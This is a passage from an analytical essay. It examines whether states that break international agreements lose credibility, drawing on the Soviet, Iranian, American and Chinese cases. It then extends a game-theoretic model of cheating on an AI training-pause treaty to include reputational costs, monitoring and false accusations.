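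Most of this was coercion. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the three European governments had offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. The American representative told the Council that the vote did not rule out "real diplomacy", according to the United Nations account of the meeting. These states would have had no reason to offer Iran terms if they had simply stopped believing it. Iran responded to the sanctions by suspending its latest arrangement with the inspectors, which made its programme harder to monitor.

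Outsiders would no longer accept Iran's declarations, so they demanded access, samples and the location of the missing material before they would deal with it. Iran still found partners in other fields, even after years of complaints from inspectors. It joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia and India, in 2023, and signed a strategic partnership treaty with Russia in January 2025.

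Even the United States returned to negotiations with Iran after it and Israel went to war with the country again on 28 February 2026. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. American officials said Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press report *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (WPLG, 2026). The IAEA's director general offered to help verify the nuclear terms (Global Issues, *US-Iran deal*, 2026). Meanwhile, the IAEA's board maintained its complaint in a new resolution that recalled the 2025 finding (IAEA, 2026).

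Those terms suit two governments that don't trust each other, because inspectors can check that uranium has been diluted and a president can withdraw a waiver overnight. They also illustrate Brewster's point that shutting out a violator may defeat the purpose of the agreement, since only Iran could give up its uranium. They were slow to take effect. In June the United States said Iran would invite inspectors back, which the vice-president, J.D. Vance, called the first step towards permanently ending Iran's nuclear weapons programme (*Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, South China Morning Post, 2026). In November the two sides were still discussing the inspectors' return, if an Al Arabiya report relayed by Aleshin (2026) of the Russian state outlet Vesti is right.

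Iran has suffered far more for its violations than the Soviet Union did for a large illegal weapons programme. This is probably because Iran was easier to punish, not because governments saw its breach as stronger evidence of unreliability. They could sanction Iran at a tolerable economic cost to themselves, and two of them could bomb it, but none could do the same to a nuclear superpower.

### America's exit from the Iran deal

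President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits. Britain, France and Germany stayed in. They set up a channel for European companies to trade with Iran without using dollars, but it handled almost no trade because most companies cared more about the American market. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

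The clearest sign of distrust came from Iran. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. Biden's negotiators could not give one, and this was one of several reasons the talks failed. Downs and Jones would expect this kind of distrust from the same partner on the same subject.

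The United States went on making agreements in other fields. Canada and Mexico signed a new North American trade agreement with it in November 2018, Japan signed a trade deal in 2019, and China signed one in January 2020. These governments had seen the United States withdraw from a deal that had taken years to negotiate. But they all faced American tariffs or the threat of them, so their signatures don't show that they still trusted American promises.

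### Tariffs on trade partners

In 2025 Trump put new tariffs on goods from Canada and Mexico, despite the trade agreement he had signed with them in 2018. He also put new tariffs on goods from South Korea, even though his first administration had renegotiated a free trade agreement with it. Because the same president had made both agreements, the partners could not attribute the tariffs to a change of leader or a misunderstanding.

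Many of the United States' trading partners conceded. Japan, South Korea and the European Union each accepted American tariffs of 15 percent on most of their exports and announced investments in the United States worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Canada retaliated at first but dropped many of its counter-tariffs in September 2025.

Governments may sign a deal with a country they distrust if refusing would leave them worse off. Many signed new deals with a country that had just disregarded old ones, but that isn't evidence that broken promises don't matter. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a partner if the other side keeps it and −5 if the other side breaks it, and refusing is worth 0. The partner should sign if it thinks the chance of compliance is above one in three, so a fall in its estimate from 86 to 30 percent would end the talks. But if the other side can impose tariffs that cost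 the partner 8 for refusing, the partner should sign even if it is certain that the other side will cheat, because losing 5 is better than losing 8.

Partners that doubt a strong state are more likely to show it by looking for alternatives. In January 2026 the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and finished negotiating another with India. That month Canada and China also agreed to lower some of their tariffs on each other's goods, including Chinese electric cars and Canadian canola. The EU had begun talks with Mercosur in 1999 and with India in 2007, so American tariffs can at most have sped them up. Canada's turn to China was sharper, since in 2024 it had matched the American 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars.

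Such hedging hurts the United States somewhat even if its partners keep signing. In the example, a partner with other markets might lose only 3, rather than 8, by refusing. It would then sign only if it thought the chance of compliance was above 13 percent, so trust would again affect its decision.

### The withdrawals of 2026

Leaving an international body differs from breaking an agreement, because most exits follow the rules. The United States left the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026, after leaving or announcing that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council, according to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). The memorandum of 7 January added dozens more. Zelinsky points out that the UN climate convention requires a year's notice, so the United States would probably leave it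 early in 2027, and that a later president would need 67 votes in the Senate to rejoin.

The list ranges from the climate convention and an agreement on fighting piracy in Asia to study groups that publish data on cotton, lead and zinc. Other states can learn little about whether the United States would defend an ally from its decision to leave a cotton committee. They may learn more about how much the government values cooperation in general, the trait Guzman thought partners would look for, when it leaves 66 bodies at once. Zelinsky concedes that it will be difficult to trace a particular harm to any one exit.

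It is too early to say whether other governments have joined fewer treaties with the United States as a result. Surveys offer some earlier evidence, but most measure something else.

Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate, who wrote the Good Authority article, surveyed people in the United States and Argentina. Argentines who read that the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement supported the agreement, international law and other institutions about as much as those who had not. Arias and Bassan-Nygate conclude that one exit is unlikely to set off a cascade of others. Their questions were about the institutions, though, so the results don't rule out that Argentines thought much less of the United States after reading the news.

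Their American results may matter more to partners. When they surveyed the same people again after the withdrawal, support for the agreement among Republicans had fallen 9.3 points. If leaving an agreement turns the president's own voters against it, a successor from the same party will find it harder to rejoin, and foreign governments have some reason to expect the withdrawal to last.

Foreigners' willingness to work with the United States can also fall for reasons unrelated to treaties. Turnbull-Dugarte, Grahn and colleagues (2025), in *Reactions to US liberal democratic decay*, showed news articles to 2,993 people in Britain. Those who read about American attacks on minority rights became less willing to collaborate with the United States and more in favour of putting other democracies first. Any decline since 2025 could therefore come from dislike of American domestic policy as well as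 from the tariffs and withdrawals that happened at about the same time.

A new president might not fully repair the damage. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain on confidence in American promises of nuclear protection. They found little evidence that the governing party mattered, but signs of political dysfunction, such as polarisation and divided government, lowered confidence. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* suggests that doubts about American reliability may therefore outlast a change of party. The experiment concerned whether the United States can keep its promises, and didn't involve a broken one. But if foreigners also blame the country's politics for its broken agreements, Brewster's reasoning suggests that repair will be slow.

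### China and the South China Sea award

In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled for the Philippines in its case against China. The tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea, and held that China had violated Philippine rights in waters where the Philippines alone may fish and drill. The ruling was binding under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China had refused to take part in the case and declared the ruling void.

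After China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea, its relations with the Philippines, the country it had wronged, improved. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines two weeks before the ruling, chose not to press it and visited Beijing in October. He came home with pledges of about $24 billion in Chinese investment and credit, much of which never arrived. In November 2020 China signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement with 14 other Asian and Pacific countries, including the Philippines and three others whose claims in the South China Sea overlap with China's (Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei).

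The Philippines changed course under Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., after repeated clashes with Chinese ships. In February 2023 it agreed to let American forces use four more of its bases, and in 2024 it signed a pact allowing Japanese troops to train on its territory. But the Philippine Senate also approved the trade agreement that includes China in February 2023.

This case fits both Blandford's account and that of Downs and Jones. The Philippines armed itself against China, as Blandford would expect, but still accepted China's commitments on tariffs, as Downs and Jones would expect. It probably armed itself more out of fear of the Chinese coastguard than because China had rejected the award. The trade agreement also has 13 other members, including Japan and Australia, so the Philippines had reason to approve it even without much trust in China.

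### China's missed purchases

China also broke its promise, made in the trade deal of January 2020, to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only 58 percent of the total it had promised, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Bown and others had also thought the targets unrealistic from the start, so missing them revealed less about China's reliability than missing modest ones would have.

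The deal allowed the United States to respond with new tariffs. The Biden administration complained but never used that procedure, and it kept the existing tariffs. The Trump administration opened a formal investigation into the missed purchases on 24 October 2025. Six days later, Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and they agreed on a truce in which China promised to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

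The United States accepted another purchase promise from China, which had missed its last one. The new promise was narrower and easier to check, since it set a yearly quantity for a single crop. The two sides also agreed to suspend many of their trade restrictions for only a year at first, so that either could quickly reimpose them. A distrustful government would want terms like these, but the United States might also have settled for them because China had just threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and can't easily get elsewhere.

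### What strong states can get away with

The Soviet Union, the United States and China all went on making important agreements after others learned of their violations. Partners reacted more strongly when negotiating on the same subject as the violation. The Soviet Union had to demolish a radar to get START, and Iran wanted the United States to guarantee that it would not leave the nuclear deal again. On other subjects, partners mostly kept making agreements with the violator and protected themselves where they could.

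This pattern agrees with Downs and Jones, who expected small and developing states to suffer more for their violations than strong ones. It seems to contradict Schmidt, who found that members of a treaty reacted more strongly when a major power left it. Both can be right, because a government loses little by failing to ratify one more multilateral convention alongside a major power, but can lose a large part of its exports by refusing a trade deal with the United States or China. Partners may therefore pull back more from strong violators in the agreements that matter least to either side.

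The United States and China would be the main parties to an AI treaty, and the neighbour in the example would probably trade with both. These cases suggest that if one of them broke the treaty, the neighbour would still sign its trade agreement with the violator. It might ask for terms that are easier to check and start looking for other customers. If it was frightened, it might also turn to the other power for protection.

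That prediction rests on few cases, all chosen because they are famous. Such a list is likely to miss a state whose partners quietly stopped proposing agreements. No one can observe what would have happened without the violation, either. The Soviet Union might have had START two years earlier, or the argument over missile defence might have delayed it just as long.

Comparing Iran with the others doesn't isolate the effect of power either. Iran is weaker than the United States or China, but it also had long-standing enemies and no nuclear weapons, and its violations concerned the weapons those enemies feared. A better comparison would include weak violators with powerful friends and strong violators with few economic ties. The cases also differ in secrecy, since only the Soviet Union and Iran hid large parts of what they were doing, as the violator of an AI treaty would. Both did so when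 outsiders were much less able to detect it than they would be under a treaty with inspectors in every known data centre.

A few cases are enough to disprove the claim that breaking a major agreement always shuts a state out of others. They are not enough to measure losses short of exclusion. If a state got slightly worse terms in hundreds of agreements, the total loss could be large without being visible in any of these histories.

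## Would the loss of credibility deter cheating on an AI treaty?

A government thinking of hiding a data centre would weigh any loss of credibility against the gain from getting ahead and its chance of getting away with it. No treaty limiting AI training exists yet, so no state has had the chance to break one. But researchers have drafted such treaties, including penalties, and an economist has modelled the decision to cheat in enough detail to show what a loss of credibility would add to deterrence.

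### How the drafts would punish cheating

One draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic steps of arithmetic) and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

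The coalition would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. Scher and colleagues also describe how the agreement might collapse into a race. Leaders may come to weigh the risk that someone's secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out responses to violations. Under Article XI, a council of 15 states that finds a violation can reprimand the violator, order extra monitoring, make it give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. Article XII permits sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort, normally after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security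 Council. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and other members may still act against its AI projects after it leaves. If the other members carried out these threats, a violator could not simply go back to racing to build AI.

Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies more on the threat of a renewed race to punish cheating. The United States and China would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors counted chips and audited data centres. The economist Li Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that such a pause works only if each country has time to respond to a secret advance by restarting its own programme.

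None of these schemes depends on other states trusting a violator less in other fields. The reprimand in Article XI comes closest, since it would be official notice to the other members that a state had broken its word. Sanctions and visa bans are linkage penalties, which punish a violation in one field by withholding benefits in another.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit its development. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to both the Associated Press (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*) and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026,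 *Urgent*).

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned unspecified safeguards, but the report describes no way to check the promise and no penalty for breaking it. A breach would also be hard to see from outside, because a missile launch looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target.

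Two other agreements from 2026 are further from limiting AI training. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

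Breaking an AI treaty might also bring a state admiration, because leading in AI confers prestige in a way that a secret stock of nerve gas does not. Bessent announced the agreement on military AI while insisting that American labs had to keep their lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. A violator whose hidden data centre had produced the world's best model might attract customers and allies as well as suspicion. They would presumably admire the model and not the deceit, and if most governments had signed the treaty, the model itself might be an embarrassment. But if the admiration were worth more to the violator than the lost trust, it would gain overall from the change in its reputation. The calculations that follow assume that it would lose.

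### The decision to cheat

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both have agreed to pause, and each must decide whether to comply or secretly carry on. If only one carries on, monitoring may reveal the cheating in time for the other to restart, and then both race. If the evidence comes too late, the cheater achieves a breakout.

In Gan's worked example, surviving is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries each expect half of that control, worth 2, if both pause or both race. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

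- Cooperation, *C*: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- Breakout, *T*: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- Racing, *R*: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival breaks out, *S*: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The injured country prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is believable. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the cheat gets only *R*, which is what it would have had without an agreement. This restoration, which Iklé thought too weak to deter cheating, can deter it in Gan's example because the cheat would lose a pact worth 2.5.

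Let *q* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat in time. Cheating is worth *qR* + (1 − *q*)*T* on average, so a country does at least as well by complying when:

*q* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32 percent

At exactly 32 percent, cheating and complying are equally attractive on average. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so an injured power that could not survive a breakout would want much better monitoring. Gan chose the values of survival and control for illustration and says there is no evidence to base them on. The example shows how one quantity changes another, but 32 percent is not an estimate for any real treaty.

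### Adding a reputational cost

Gan's model has no reputational cost, so the results in the rest of this discussion that involve one are an extension and not Gan's own. Suppose that a state caught cheating loses an amount *L* in its other agreements, on the same scale as the other payoffs. If only failed cheats pay, inspectors' required chance of success becomes:

*q* ≥ 1 − (*C* − *R* + *L*) / (*T* − *R* + *L*) = (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R* + *L*)

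If other states also find out about successful cheating and penalize it by the same amount, *L* is subtracted from the value of cheating whether or not it succeeds, and the condition is *q* ≥ (*T* − *C* − *L*) / (*T* − *R*).

| *L* | *T* = 3.2, only failed cheats pay | *T* = 3.2, all cheats pay | *T* = 10, only failed cheats pay | *T* = 10, all cheats pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% | 83% | 83% |
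| 0.15 | 30% | 25% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 9% | 79% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0% | 77% | 76% |

With *T* at 3.2, which cheats lose credibility matters more than how much they lose. A loss of 0.7 for every cheat wipes out the whole gain from a breakout, so the treaty would need no monitoring to deter cheating, as long as the truth eventually came out. If only failed cheats suffer that loss, the required chance of detection falls by about eight percentage points. The effect is small because a government that cheats is hoping to succeed, and if it fails, it has already lost most of what it hoped to gain.

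In both cases, reputation deters cheating less when the prize is larger. With *T* at 10, inspectors need an 83 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, and a reputational loss of 0.5 lowers that by only four or five percentage points. Without monitoring, *L* would have to be 7.5 to deter cheating.

But raising *T* alone departs from Gan's formulas, in which a bigger prize also makes cooperation and racing more valuable, because each country still expects half of the control. For a breakout to be worth 10, control must be worth 12.5, which makes *C* about 6.3 and *R* about 3.6. The required chance of detection is then 57 percent, and a loss of 0.5 when cheating fails lowers it to 53 percent. The requirement never passes 70 percent, however large the prize. The table's figures for *T* = 10 apply to a government that thinks it can get the larger prize only through a secret breakout. A government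 that expects to share the larger prize if it keeps the treaty is easier to deter, but reputation does just as little to deter it.

### Reputation and the cost of inspectors

A reputational penalty would also benefit honest governments, because they could spend less on monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed at the start of the pause costs each country 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. If failed attempts to cheat carried an *L* of 0.15, the monitoring cost would fall to about 0.80, the same saving as if monitoring had become 8 percent cheaper.

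Monitoring also becomes more expensive over time, which is the clock in Gan's title. Computing power keeps increasing during a pause, so a secret programme launched later needs less time to catch up with the frozen leader. The follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years of compliance. Inspectors then have less time to find the programme, so monitoring must intensify, until it costs more than either country gains from the pact. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. A reputational penalty of 0.15 would delay it to about month 21, and a penalty of 0.5 to nearly month 26. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay it to about month 32.

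Closely matched rivals have less time to respond, so reputation would have to be a stronger deterrent. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the two countries could not even start a pause. *L* would have to be about 1 for reputation alone to make a pause possible.

Reputation would matter most if the injured power did not dare to race. Gan also considers the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing during the first six months, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Any deterrence would have to come from outside the treaty, but a loss of reputation would need to outweigh the whole gain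 from cheating, *T* − *C*, even if inspectors were certain to catch the cheat.

### How large could the cost be?

The best available starting point is Schmidt's estimate that, after a state left a treaty, the other members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it than they otherwise would have. If the violator of an AI treaty lost 7.9 percent of the value of its other treaties, those treaties would have to be worth about 1.9 to it for *L* to be 0.15, and 6.3 for *L* to be 0.5. Both figures are more than the 1.5 that the AI pact itself is worth to it compared with racing.

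Even 1.9 looks too high on Gan's scale, where everything a country gets from surviving, apart from strategic control, is worth 1. Trade, fisheries and aviation agreements must be part of that 1. If they made up all of it, *L* would be 0.08, and the required chance of detection would fall from 31.8 to 30.7 percent. *L* could be higher because some alliances also contribute to strategic control, but this estimate suggests that reputation would lower the required chance of detection by about one percentage point.

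The risk of catastrophe reduces *L* further. In the example, a state caught cheating enters a race with a 40 percent chance of destroying everything, and if that happens, the state has no reputation left to lose. For the loss to average 0.15, the other treaties would have to be worth 3.2.

This calculation is very rough. Schmidt counted ratifications, not their value, and governments probably skip the least valuable treaties first. His figure also excludes existing treaties. With a loss of 2 percent, the low end of his simpler regressions, the other treaties would have to be worth 7.5 for *L* to reach 0.15. But nearly all of his exits were lawful, and a secret violation should alarm partners more than a lawful exit does. If expected compliance fell by 0.23 and partners acted on half of that, as in the earlier trade example, the violator would lose 11.5 percent of the value, so treaties worth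 1.3 would be enough.

In the earlier invented example, permanent distrust cost a state with twenty trade agreements about $135 billion. That would amount to an *L* of 0.15 only if avoiding the race were worth about $1.35 trillion to the state. Governments worried enough about a race to sign such a treaty would surely value avoiding it at far more than that, which would make the reputational cost smaller by comparison.

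### Would a winner pay?

The large effects in the table come from assuming that states that cheat successfully are punished too. Gan's model instead assumes that a late breakout ends the game, with no punishment afterwards. This is realistic for a state that wins a decisive advantage by cheating. If it can impose terms on its rivals, it does not need their trust, and its neighbours may want good relations with it whatever they think of its promises.

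A successful breakout might not be decisive, though. Gan points out that in the calibrated scenario a follower could cheat from the first day, overtake the paused leader and still lose. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, it would be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at about month 40. A follower with only a temporary lead would still need export markets, lenders and allies, so having cheated would hurt it to some extent.

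Suppose that *L* is 0.5 and a successful cheat incurs half of it. The required chance of detection is then 18 percent, midway between the 26 percent when only failed cheats incur *L* and the 9 percent when all do. How much reputation adds to deterrence therefore depends on what the potential cheat expects to win. The threat of a lost reputation would deter a government that hoped for a few months' lead much better than one that hoped for permanent dominance, which is the kind an AI treaty most needs to deter.

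### Third states and a two-party pact

If only the United States and China signed, the only other member left to react to a violation would be the rival now racing against the violator, and it would have little left to withhold. Wu reports that in 2026 the two countries were working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of each other's goods, mostly harmless ones such as farm products and holiday decorations. Losing those cuts would annoy exporters but would hardly change a decision about leading in AI. The injured power would also be likely to withdraw them as a linkage penalty.

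If the treaty had only two parties, every other state would be a non-member, and in Schmidt's data non-members did not change their behavior. He also found no clear effect among members of small treaties. If third states did not react, *L* would be close to zero for a two-party pact, and Gan's 32 percent would not change.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The non-members in Schmidt's study saw lawful exits, and research on alliances and investment suggests that onlookers do learn from how a state treats others. Small reactions from many third states could together outweigh a strong one from a single rival. But no study has measured how third states react to a secret violation of a two-party arms treaty, so negotiators should not count on their reaction to deter cheating.

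### Where the two conditions pull apart

Downs and Jones expect a state that breaks one agreement to lose the trust of its partners in another only if the same kind of shock could affect both agreements and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

The second condition holds for almost every partner of a state that breaks an AI treaty. If avoiding a race is worth more to the violator than any trade agreement, a government that broke the AI treaty might break any other agreement too. But the first condition fails for most partners, because a chance to pull ahead in AI is an unusual temptation that gives a government no new reason to cheat on fishing quotas or stop paying its bondholders. A partner has reason to worry only if both conditions hold, so the loss of credibility should be limited to agreements that a race would also tempt the state to break, such as those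 on chips, cyber operations, cloud computing and defence.

That shrinks *L* again. If those agreements made up a fifth of the value of the violator's other treaties and lost 7.9 percent of their value, the other treaties would together have to be worth about 9.5 for *L* to reach 0.15.

The first condition might hold more widely if AI became powerful enough to change a country's interests in every field. A state whose AI systems could design its medicines, run its factories and defend its borders would depend less on its trading partners and allies, so each of them would have a reason to doubt its promises. The distrust would then spread as far as Guzman expects. But the state's independence would also make its agreements less valuable to it, so it would lose less if its partners withdrew. In the formula for reputational cost, the fall in expected compliance would grow while the value of the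 agreements to the violator shrank.

### False accusations

Inspectors in Gan's model never accuse an innocent country. Gan notes that including false accusations would require a richer model, and that they could make cooperation harder. False accusations would also damage the reputations of honest states.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a country that has complied. If they do, the treaty collapses and the country loses as much trust as if it had cheated. With *L* at 0.5, complying is then worth 2.4 on average instead of 2.5. The chance of catching a real cheat needed to deter cheating rises from 26 to 30 percent, which reverses more than half of the reduction that came from the threat of losing trust. The country also has less reason to sign the treaty.

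False findings make true ones less convincing as well. In the earlier example of reliable and unreliable states, 14 of every 100 would break a treaty. If inspectors catch 32 percent of those 14 and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the other 86, they make about nine accusations, of which about half are true. A neighbour that knew this, and had no other evidence, would lower its estimate of an accused state's compliance by about 0.10 instead of 0.23, whether or not the state was guilty.

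A government might also make a false accusation on purpose. If it wanted to leave the treaty and race, it could accuse its rival first, free itself from the limits and leave the rival with the blame. The more a finding hurts the accused, the more useful a false accusation becomes. An honest state that feared this might value its right to deny a charge as much as a guilty one would, so a treaty can't solve the problem of denials simply by making accusations harder to deny.

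### Terms that would raise the cost

Negotiators could write terms into a treaty that would make partners trust a violator less, or terms that would punish it in other ways.

| Term | What it would change | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wide membership | More states would have received the broken promise themselves | Reputational |
| Public findings by a neutral body | Other governments would be surer of what happened | Reputational |
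| Short agreements that need renewal | Each new AI agreement would depend on the record under the last | Reputational, but only within AI |
| Automatic loss of trade benefits | A finding would cut the violator's exports | Linkage penalty |
| Sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets | Members would put pressure on the violator to stop | Linkage penalty |
| Surrender of chips | The violator would lose the means to race | Neither, since it applies within AI |

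Wide membership has the best evidence behind it. On Schmidt's averages, a violator with 59 fellow members would miss about 68 ratifications over seven years, compared with about one if it had a single fellow member. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would get some of this benefit because it aims for almost universal membership. However, the council governing the agreement would start with only the United States and China. This speeds up decisions but creates a problem when one of the two is the suspect. Third states would hear the charge from the suspect's main rival, and the suspect would sit on the council that had to deal with it.

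A neutral body would be more convincing. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires its inspection agency to give every member enough information to judge for itself when the agency concludes that a declared training run breaks the treaty. If the agency also had to do this for hidden runs, and to make the information public, lenders and non-members could judge too. The inspectors would need methods that both powers trusted before any dispute began. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn general goals for AI into specific claims that inspectors can check, and how the two countries could develop the tools together. The paper is about verification, not punishment, but violations are harder to deny or invent when both sides have already agreed how to check for them.

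Public findings should not delay the response. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement's life by about four months, roughly twice the time that a reputational penalty of 0.15 adds. If an injured power had to wait for a neutral ruling before restarting, the delay would weaken deterrence more than the ruling could strengthen it. The treaty could let the injured power respond at once on its own evidence while a neutral body determined who was telling the truth. If the body later found the charge false, the accuser's reputation would suffer instead, which would also discourage deliberate false accusations.

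Gan suggests that renewing an agreement repeatedly could make cooperation easier because each side would have more future cooperation to protect. But that incentive would end if the agreement collapsed.

Exit terms affect reputation less directly. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a state that withdraws must give up its large groups of chips, so a government that wanted to race would gain almost nothing by leaving lawfully and would be tempted to cheat instead. If leaving were easier, cheating would be stronger evidence that a state is unreliable, because it could have left lawfully. But an easier exit would also let a state race with its reputation largely intact, and few negotiators would accept that just to make cheating more damaging to a state's reputation.

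Linkage penalties could be much larger than the losses from distrust alone. A government deciding whether to cheat has no reason to care whether its exports would fall from distrust or from punishment, so either loss could count towards *L*. American controls on chip sales are a separate penalty, already in force without any treaty. Linkage penalties would deter a violator only about half as much, though, if it expected an even chance that its rivals would lift them in exchange for a new AI agreement.

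Trade penalties would be more dependable if the treaty suspended a violator's trade benefits automatically. A member that kept trading with the violator as before would then be breaking the AI treaty itself and risking its own reputation. Small members might still prefer that risk to losing the American or Chinese market, as many governments did when they accepted American tariffs in 2025.
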